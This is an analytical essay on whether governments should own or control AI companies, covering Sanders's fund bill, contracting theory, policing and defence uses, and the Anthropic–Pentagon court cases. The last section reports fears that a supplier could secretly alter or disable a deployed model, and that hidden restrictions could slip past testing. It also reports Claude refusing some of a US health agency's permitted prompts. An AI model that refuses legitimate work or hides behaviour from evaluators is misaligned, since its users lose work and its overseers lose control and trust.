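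The administration had already made about 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including the Intel stake. Schena points out that the income goes back to the government with no set purpose. He found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI. Without such a rule, that income would help a laid-off worker no more than any other government revenue.

The government already has something like a non-voting share in every profitable company, because it collects 21% of their taxable profits. If the aim is only to raise money, it could collect more without appointing any directors. The advantage of shares is that they gain value years before a company makes a profit, but the public can spend that gain early only by selling, which Sanders wants the fund to avoid. People with very different politics prefer taxes for this purpose. Adam Thierer of the R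 Street Institute, who calls public stakes "AI socialism", would accept broad-based taxes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested funding a basic income through taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

Taxes have also drawn more attention in Congress since July. By September, members had a bill to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden had proposed a new excise tax, with part of the revenue for displaced workers, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Sanders's bill went to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no further action in August. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

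By the summer, talks with OpenAI about the stakes that Trump and Altman had discussed were also at a very early stage, and Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Axios noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress because the law used for the Intel purchase covers only chips.

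### National laboratories and a public option

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. They think investors might, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while Chinese developers give away models nearly as good. After nationalisation, the government would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and local or regional public bodies would run the data centres much as they run water or electricity utilities.

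Waiting would make the purchase far cheaper. But if models go out of date within months, the government would mainly be buying a team of researchers, whose pay Schneier and Nathan Sanders would then cut to civil service levels. They accept that some researchers would leave. Existing national laboratories are more flexible. Contractors run all but one of the 17 that the Department of Energy owns, partly so that they can hire outside the civil service. Investors have not given up on Anthropic so far, and they bought its shares when it listed in November 2026.

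The government could create a public option without waiting for a collapse. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, proposed that the US government build and run its own cloud infrastructure, datasets and models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities. Companies might have to separate their chipmaking, cloud and model businesses, as some railways once had to give up their coal businesses, and would have to serve all customers on equal terms. The government would then have AI that no company's owner could cut off, and its own experts would be better at judging what contractors offered.

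Glenn Lockwood, who had worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI infrastructure business, wrote an angry reply to the Vanderbilt paper, *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main objection is that the government cannot hire the people it would need. He thinks the "more affordable mission-driven staff" hoped for in the paper do not exist in AI, because people with the skills can earn far more elsewhere. He adds that much of the software is already open source, and that the Department of Energy gets its supercomputers by working with private suppliers. He also warns that AI companies, unlike water companies, can move abroad to escape regulation.

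Lockwood works in the industry that the Vanderbilt paper proposes to regulate, but his point about hiring is strong. His point about moving abroad is weaker, because a company that left would still want American customers, and regulators could set terms for selling to them. The paper also raised the risk that a contractor might withhold something important over a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put its models to every lawful use. It was still willing to supply them for most purposes, but the refusal showed that the risk was real.

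Switzerland has built a modest public option. In September 2025, two of its universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that anyone can download, along with details of its training data. Its largest version has 70 billion weights, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek's R1. An agency could use a model like this to translate or sort documents without asking a company's permission, but it would still need a private supplier for work that only frontier models can do. Governments can also run other developers' published models on their own servers, which takes a few good engineers and avoids the cost of training.

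### Innovation, capture and cronyism

Thierer argues that competition is how an industry finds out which ideas work, and that officials who part-own AI companies would choose the winners. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* makes a similar case against Sanders's bill. The bill treats companies more equally than the Trump administration's case-by-case deals do, since every company above its sales threshold would owe the same half stake. But a start-up whose sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half of the company. Some founders would sell their companies or stop growing them before reaching the threshold, and investors would pay less for shares in any start-up that might reach it.

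Thierer's evidence on capture comes largely from regulation. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that officials responsible for an industry come to identify the public interest with the companies already in it. Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, in the late 1970s and concluded that the only solution was to abolish it. Because the board did not own the airlines, Kahn's experience counts at least as much against the Vanderbilt plan for utility-style regulation as against public shares.

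However, if millions of Americans received a payment based on the value of today's AI companies, politicians would have a new reason to protect those companies from cheap rivals, including free models. The fund would own half of each leading company, so it would gain little when one took customers from another and would lose when they cut their prices. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' behaviour. The American Action Forum asks how anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same goals, and I see no answer in the bill.

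The forum overstates the law when it says that common ownership is generally illegal. Large index funds own shares in most competing American companies. The Clayton Act does restrict having the same people on the boards of competitors. Index funds do not usually appoint directors, but the commission would.

The forum fears cronyism, with companies that are choosing a supplier asking "who has the best relationship with the White House?" Many already have reason to ask, as the government's dealings with Intel and Nvidia showed. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defend public stakes but criticise Trump for making his deals with almost no public debate. Published votes and a ban on commissioners holding AI shares would make favours harder to hide than they are now. Wilkins and Tucker also note that governments own parts of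 Volkswagen and Renault, which remain commercial companies. But those are minority stakes, and neither company has to raise money as fast as a frontier AI developer.

### How have other state-owned companies performed?

In *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed research on thousands of companies that governments had owned or sold. They concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones, and that companies usually improved after privatisation. One of the studies they drew on, by Megginson and two colleagues in 1994, compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after governments sold shares in them. On average, sales, profitability, investment and output per worker rose, and the companies did not cut jobs overall.

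Such comparisons can make privatisation look better than it is. Governments often sell their healthiest companies first and open the industry to competition at about the same time. A state company will also look inefficient if it follows ministers' orders to keep prices low or retain surplus workers.

Later researchers dealt with some of these problems by following large numbers of companies for many years. A 2006 study by David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy covered nearly all the formerly state-owned manufacturers in four formerly communist countries. They estimated that privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3% in Russia. Sales to foreign owners had larger benefits in all four. The effect evidently depends heavily on who the private owners are and what kind of country they operate in. In 2020 the International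 Monetary Fund compared companies in 109 countries and found state-owned ones about a third less productive on average, with worse results where corruption was common.

The evidence on partial state ownership, which Sanders proposes, is mixed. A 1989 study by Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining of the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States found that companies with both state and private owners did substantially worse than private ones, and often no better than those the state owned outright. But Nandini Gupta found in 2005 that Indian state companies became more profitable and productive after the government sold a minority of their shares on the stock market, even though it kept control. She attributes this to the share price, which lets outsiders judge managers. Sanders's fund would leave half of each company in private hands, so the listed ones would keep a share price.

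Most of these studies measure profit and productivity rather than innovation. A 2017 study by Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu found that innovation increased after Chinese state companies were privatised, especially in cities that protected intellectual property well. In electricity, however, Tooraj Jamasb and Michael Pollitt reported in 2008 that research spending had fallen substantially in countries that opened the industry to competition, a change that often included privatisation. Private owners seem to cut research that would take a long time to become profitable. That is an argument for governments to fund such research, for example on AI safety, which they can do without owning the companies.

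This evidence applies only loosely to AI. The companies in these studies mostly made steel, ran telephone networks or supplied power, and nearly all of them were moving from state to private ownership. Economists have few cases of a government taking half of a fast-growing private company whose staff could quickly leave for a competitor. Still, private ownership has tended to do best in competitive industries, and frontier AI is very competitive. The findings give good reason to expect that a government with half the votes, and several goals besides profit, would slow AI companies down. There is much less reason to expect this from a 5% stake without votes, which would leave managers about as free as before.

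## Why single out national security and policing?

Private ownership tends to work best when customers can judge a product and leave a bad supplier. A driver whom a police camera mistakes for a fugitive is not the customer and cannot switch to another police force. For this reason, some people who would leave AI companies in private hands make an exception for defence, intelligence and policing. Their argument has six steps:

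1. Armies, intelligence services and police use force or coercion, or help others to use it.
2. The people affected cannot opt out.
3. Secrecy stops courts, journalists and competitors from finding many of the mistakes.
4. Nobody can undo some of those mistakes, such as a death or years in prison.
5. Nobody should hold this kind of power over other people on private authority alone.
6. So when a company's choices help to decide how the state uses force, a public authority must be able to approve or overrule them.

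The first four steps are factual claims, and they fit some uses of AI much better than others. US federal agencies already use AI in weapon systems, services for veterans and routine administration, according to the GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress. Even some military uses, such as shortening a general's speech, involve no coercion.

The conclusion is about a company's choices, not its ownership. To justify public ownership, one would also have to show that contracts and inspections cannot control those choices.

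### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. The model assumes that no contract covers everything, an idea Hart had earlier developed with Grossman. One manager runs a facility such as a prison. Either the government owns the facility and employs the manager, or the manager owns it and works under contract.

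The contract describes a basic service with benefit B₀ to society and cost C₀. The manager can then put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Improvements are worth β(i), after subtracting what they add to the running costs. The final benefit and cost are:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Both sides can see all of this, but neither could prove it to a court, so they cannot put it in the contract.

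A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the savings, and the public bears the loss of quality. To get paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate a new price with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the loss of quality comes up in the negotiation. But the government can replace a public manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. Without the manager, it would lose a share λ of the gains, between 0 and 1, and the manager gets half of that share.

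Each manager adds effort until the last dollar's worth brings in exactly one dollar. In the table, a prime mark means the gain from one more dollar of effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public owner | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner's equation for cutting costs omits b′(e), so the owner ignores the damage and cuts too much. The owner also does too little to improve quality, but at least as much as a public manager. The public manager does too little to cut costs and too little to improve quality. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be better or worse.

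### A vendor that cuts its tests

Suppose a police force hires a vendor to run software that picks out vehicles for armed officers to stop. The contract sets an accuracy target on an agreed set of images. It cannot list every condition that might affect the software in use, such as a cracked lens or a new style of number plate, so the vendor decides how much extra testing to do.

The numbers in this example are invented. Effort, e, is the cost of finding and making cuts to testing. In units of $100,000, the cuts save c(e) = 8√e and cause b(e) = 6√e in damage, mostly to drivers whom officers stop by mistake. The cuts therefore cause $3 of damage for every $4 they save. λ is ½.

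| | Best for society | Vendor owns the system | Police own the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | $100,000 | $1,600,000 | $6,250 |
| Savings | $800,000 | $3,200,000 | $200,000 |
| Damage | $600,000 | $2,400,000 | $150,000 |
| Net gain to society | $100,000 | −$800,000 | $43,750 |

The vendor makes $1.6 million from the cuts without breaking the contract, and society as a whole loses $800,000. Under police ownership, the manager passes up some worthwhile savings but does no net harm.

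Innovation could reverse the result. If the value of improvements also rises with the square root of effort, the vendor's improvements will be worth twice the public manager's. Private ownership is then better if the vendor's improvements are worth more than $2.7 million.

The example keeps the model's assumption that cuts save at least as much as the damage they cause, which is generous to the vendor. If a missed fault could get a driver shot, the damage might exceed the savings, and it would be best to cut nothing. The vendor would still spend $1.6 million on cuts because it does not count the damage.

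But the police could fix this without buying the vendor. In the model, public ownership helps because it gives the government the right to approve changes, and a contract could grant that right for changes to testing alone. The police would then need staff who can tell when the vendor has dropped a test.

Hart and colleagues apply the model mainly to prisons, where the evidence is suggestive but limited. Tennessee compared one private prison with two state prisons over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the state prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state's report gave these figures little weight because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently.

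The contractor running a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey won the work with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract allowed it to hire people whose experience was guarding goods in warehouses. The contractor also skipped training that the contract required, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the terms. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

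Competition could correct some of this if the people who suffer from bad quality could choose another provider, but prisoners and the drivers in the example can't.

Public managers may also be careless for reasons outside the model. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes their weak incentives to the likelihood that the government will cover their losses (a "soft budget") rather than to how easily it can replace them. If so, a state AI developer might be inefficient even if its leading researchers were irreplaceable.

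With police and armed forces, Hart and colleagues worry more about blackmail than about cost-cutting. They imagine a company that owns a country's nuclear weapons and demands a huge payment during an emergency. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a company, the government would have to wait for a breach of contract, which might be too late.

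An AI company that only supplies software has much less power than that. It could still withhold a model that an army relies on, and the army would be in a weak position if it had no other supplier.

### Does it matter who carries out the order?

The economic argument depends on results, so it gives no reason to object to a contractor who does the job as well as an official would. In *The Case Against Privatization*, Dorfman and Harel object even then, using private prisons and mercenaries as examples. In their view, a private guard who does exactly what the state ordered has only conformed to the order, and the state itself has not carried it out. This matters because punishment expresses a community's condemnation of a crime, which a company cannot do on the community's behalf. Similarly, mercenaries can win a battle without fighting for the public good of the country that hired them.

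In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), the same two philosophers add the political objection that when private bodies take over public work, citizens lose their connection to the decisions and stop feeling responsible for them.

Chiara Cordelli makes a related argument in her 2020 book *The Privatized State*. A democratic government may coerce people because it acts in everyone's name, under rules everyone helped make. Contractors with wide discretion have no such authority, so the people under their power are subject to the will of other private individuals, even if the contractors mean well. This argument applies quite directly to AI companies. A company's training decisions influence which behaviour its model flags as suspicious and how confident its output sounds, and no voter or legislator had a say in either.

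The Supreme Court of Israel has adopted a version of this argument. In 2004 the Israeli parliament authorised a single private prison for up to 800 inmates near Beersheba. The court stopped it from opening in March 2009 and struck down the law that November, by eight votes to one, in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance*. The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, accepted that nobody had proved that private prisons treat inmates worse, but held that the law still violated inmates' rights to liberty and dignity. The law let the company's employees use force, strip-search inmates and fire weapons to prevent an escape, and let its prison governor isolate an inmate for up to 48 hours. In her view, having a profit-seeking company exercise these powers turned the inmates into a means of making money.

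The company replied that the state was only getting private help with its own work. The Supreme Court of Israel disagreed, because the company's staff would exercise discretion all day, often in emergencies, and state supervisors could review their decisions only afterwards. Justice Edmond Levy dissented. He thought the state had merely exchanged its powers for supervisory ones and that the court should wait to see how the prison worked.

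In *Constitutional limits to privatization*, Medina (2010) considers the outcome defensible but would have based it on a constitutional ban on privatising core state powers rather than on prisoners' rights. Medina also calls the court's analysis "profoundly non-empirical" because it assumes rather than shows that profit-making employers create a risk of abuse.

Even strong supporters of public provision accept some contracting. O'Neill (2024), in *Public Provision in Democratic Societies*, agrees with the philosopher Joseph Heath that some privatisation is "anodyne". Buying software for public employees to use seems closer to this kind of privatisation than to contracting out a prison. An officer who reads a model's summary and decides whether to make an arrest is still a public official carrying out a public duty.

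The moral objection gets stronger as the officer's part in the decision gets smaller. But it would then also apply to a state-owned model, because a model is not an official whom citizens can question or dismiss, whoever owns it. The moral argument therefore supports keeping officials in charge of decisions more than it supports nationalising the company that makes the software.

### Work that US policy reserves for officials

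US federal law calls a function "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers decisions that significantly affect people's lives, liberty or property. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) gives agencies two tests for functions not already on its list of examples, and contractors may not perform a function that meets either test.

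One test is whether the function uses the sovereign powers of the United States, as arresting someone or sentencing them to prison does. The other is whether it involves choosing a course of action for the government without existing policies to limit the choice and officials to review it. A contractor may draw up the options or carry out a decision if an official can overrule the contractor.

The list includes combat, commanding military forces, conducting criminal investigations, controlling intelligence operations and judging legal cases. Before finalising it, the office received about 30,000 copies of a form letter asking it to reserve all security and intelligence work, and weapons repair, for the government. It added combat to the list but did not widen the definition. Detaining and transporting prisoners is only "closely associated" with government functions, so contractors may do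 it under closer supervision, whereas the Israeli court would have allowed companies to do much less.

The policy also warns that a contractor's work must not come "so close to a final agency product" that the official has no real decision left to make. AI could create the same problem. Suppose a model recommends 500 people for detention in an eight-hour shift, and one officer has to approve each case. The officer has less than a minute per person, so in practice the model makes most of the decisions, even though the officer formally makes them all.

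Some agencies already limit AI in this way in routine work. US Special Operations Command told bidders for a contract that AI might summarise their proposals and point out weaknesses, but officials would make every final judgement, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*.

For work that is "critical" but open to contractors, an agency must keep enough expertise of its own to supervise them. It must also be able to continue the work with its own staff or another supplier if a contractor defaults. An agency that built its intelligence analysis around one company's model, with no tested replacement, would have trouble meeting this standard.

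These rules have survived the Trump administration's rewriting of federal procurement. Manning (2026) confirms in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, a memo for the government's personnel office, that the new rules keep the 2011 policy. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that no contract gives inherently governmental work to a contractor.

The definition of an inherently governmental function now matters more because the Defense Department wants to privatize much of what falls outside it. In April 2025 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that all functions that are not inherently governmental "should be prioritized for privatization", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026).

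However, the policy is guidance for federal agencies, so it does not bind the city and county forces that do most American policing. It also gives nobody a right to sue. If a contractor's software in effect selected someone for arrest, that person would need some other law to challenge the decision.

### Do other domains score as high?

If force, lack of choice, secrecy and irreversible errors justify public control, they should justify it wherever they occur. The table applies these criteria to eight domains. The ratings are judgements about typical high-stakes uses, and the last column gives examples from the American policy.

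| Domain | Force or coercion | Difficulty of opting out | Secrecy | Irreversible errors | Reserved for US officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | High | High | High | High | Combat, command of forces |
| Intelligence | Medium | High | High | Medium | Control of operations |
| Policing | High | High | Medium | High | Arrests, criminal investigations |
| Border control | High | High | Medium | High | Arrests |
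| Courts | High | High | Low | High | Prosecution, judgment |
| Welfare decisions | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Value judgements about entitlements |
| Critical infrastructure | Low | High | Medium | High | Not listed |
| Medicine | Low | Low | Low | High | Not listed |

The objection is right about border control, which scores the same as policing. Immigration officers can detain people and send them back to countries where they are in danger, and a refugee cannot choose a better border agency. There is no good reason to regulate a police force's AI and exempt a border agency's.

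Courts come close too, but judges usually sit in public and give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. A private vendor can weaken those checks by bringing some of the secrecy of policing into an open proceeding. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing, even though the defendant could not examine the company's secret method. The court required warnings about the score's limits.

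Welfare agencies rarely use physical force, but people who need benefits to pay the rent cannot get them elsewhere. An agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but by then the claimant may have lost their home. This is a strong case for a right to an explanation and a quick appeal, and a somewhat weaker case for controlling the company that supplies the software.

Medicine and infrastructure score high on irreversible harm, and a failed power grid could kill more people than a police error. But patients can normally refuse treatment or ask for a second opinion, and they can sue. They are poor judges of medical quality, as Hart and colleagues point out, so competition protects them only partly. Governments therefore license doctors and test medicines, mostly without owning drug companies, and they also regulate private electricity companies. Danger alone thus seems to justify inspection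 and licensing.

Defence and intelligence stand out mainly for their secrecy. An intelligence service may wrongly watch someone who never finds out and so cannot complain. Defence and intelligence therefore need special oversight bodies more than hospitals do.

The criteria apply to particular uses rather than whole agencies. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy advises agencies to break a function into its activities, since only some of them may need an official to perform them. A police payroll program would score low on every criterion except the difficulty of opting out.

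### Why software differs from a rifle

Armies and police have long bought rifles, vehicles and radios from private companies, and few people think this gives the manufacturers power over the use of force. Hart and colleagues recommend private production of weapons. A government can specify a missile's range and accuracy and then test it, so the maker has little room to cut quality unnoticed. Private companies also have more reason to innovate, which matters a great deal in weapons design.

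Much police and military AI fits this description. An army can test whether a drone's navigation software keeps it on course, and a police force can measure how often a face-matching system is wrong under known conditions. An agency can buy such systems from a private company much as it buys a radio, as long as it repeats the tests after every update.

A general-purpose model is harder to specify in a contract than a rifle. An analyst may ask the model whether a series of messages suggests an attack, and no contract could set out the right answer to every such question. Unlike a rifle, the model might influence whom a soldier regards as an enemy. A company that hosts its own model can also change it after the sale.

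Frontier AI differs from other military equipment only in degree, since modern fighter aircraft also depend on their makers for software and spare parts. The case for public approval is strongest when software affects judgements about whom to stop, detain or attack, and when the agency cannot test those judgements thoroughly in advance.

### Controlling the supplier does not control the agency

These arguments all concern the private supplier, which might cut back on testing, hold back an update or build a secret loyalty into a model. The agency using the model is another source of danger, because it could track journalists with a model that works perfectly.

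The economic model mostly leaves out the second danger. Hart and colleagues first assume that the official in charge perfectly represents society. When they relax this assumption, they consider politicians who take bribes or give jobs to their supporters, but not an agency that abuses the people under its power. Their equations can help a police force decide whether to own its software, but they do not address whether citizens should trust the police force with it.

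Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how much harm a public agency can do with a system under its own control. From 2015, the government used an automated method to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It averaged their annual income across fortnights and demanded repayment when the result did not match what they had reported. This wrongly made many people with irregular work appear to owe money. The government claimed debts from more than 400,000 people before it conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful. Buying out a software company would not have prevented this, because officials had chosen the method themselves. Earlier legal review and a requirement to prove each debt could have prevented most of the harm.

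The two dangers therefore need different remedies. An agency can protect itself from a supplier by inspecting the model, approving changes to it and keeping a second supplier ready. Legislators can protect people from the agency by requiring a warrant for certain searches, making police tell defendants when AI contributed to an arrest, and giving an independent inspector access to the agency's records. These rules would be just as necessary if the state had built the model.

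A private company can refuse an agency's request, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but this protection is unreliable. The company's directors may agree if the contract is large enough, or a competitor may accept the work instead. Voters did not choose the directors or the competitor.

The police force in the earlier example could buy its vehicle software outright, restore every test and nearly eliminate its mistakes. It could then use the software to stop everyone who had driven to a demonstration. Better testing would only help it find the right cars, so protecting the drivers would require a law against such stops and a court willing to enforce it.

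## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI?

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the US Department of Defense could declare Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused an "any lawful use" clause. The court records show in unusual detail how an AI company and a military negotiate limits on a model's use.

### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 and gained access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had already received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon had no apparent doubts about it. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court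 for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and it argued that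 existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about Claude's reliability, but it has no special authority on what surveillance law should allow.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

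Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

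President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

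Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies. Under both, an official must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

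| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
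| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Required first, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost in September 2026 |

Michael made the government's case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines, and that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a Pentagon software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had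 told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael's main technical fear was unfounded. Anthropic gave the district court undisputed evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract. The company would have to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test that model before using it.

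The government's lawyers then argued that a new model might contain hidden restrictions that the tests would miss. At a July hearing, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Frontier AI is indeed hard to evaluate, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

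### Retaliation or a failed negotiation?

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In her final judgment on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

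The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States was then at war with Iran. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

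Both courts accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public advocacy and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the harm. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument of Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway, and acted against the company only when it refused a contract term.

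Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The restrictions had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael had written that the risk grew because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought it implausible that officials who really feared sabotage would have kept negotiating with Anthropic, or later discussed working with it on Mythos.

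The two courts were also judging different actions. Lin considered Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under § 4713. The government could have excluded Anthropic for a contractual reason and still intended the wider measures as punishment. Lin also required the government to prove that it would have treated Anthropic the same way if the company had refused quietly, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

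The majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped wanting Anthropic as a supplier, but it explains less well why the Pentagon used a law against sabotage. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that the government could simply choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

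### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

Section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had in mind hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company that openly states its terms.

The majority relied on dictionary definitions instead. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, Anthropic fits both definitions whatever its motives, because it controls what Claude will do and declines to allow some uses.

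The majority also pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. In one case Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can hinder officials, but it has little bearing on the two military restrictions, which were terms in a contract.

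The law's wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" in § 4713 where the older statute uses "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests Congress meant something similar. If the phrase covered any skilful control of a product, the rest of the list would hardly be needed.

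In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk. She did not decide the free speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

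A company might sell the army mapping software that stops working when the licence expires. It controls the product and declines to allow some uses, so it seems to meet the majority's definition. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference on national security, so a court might not examine those findings closely. Henderson's reading is more convincing because it keeps a law about sabotage from covering ordinary licence terms.

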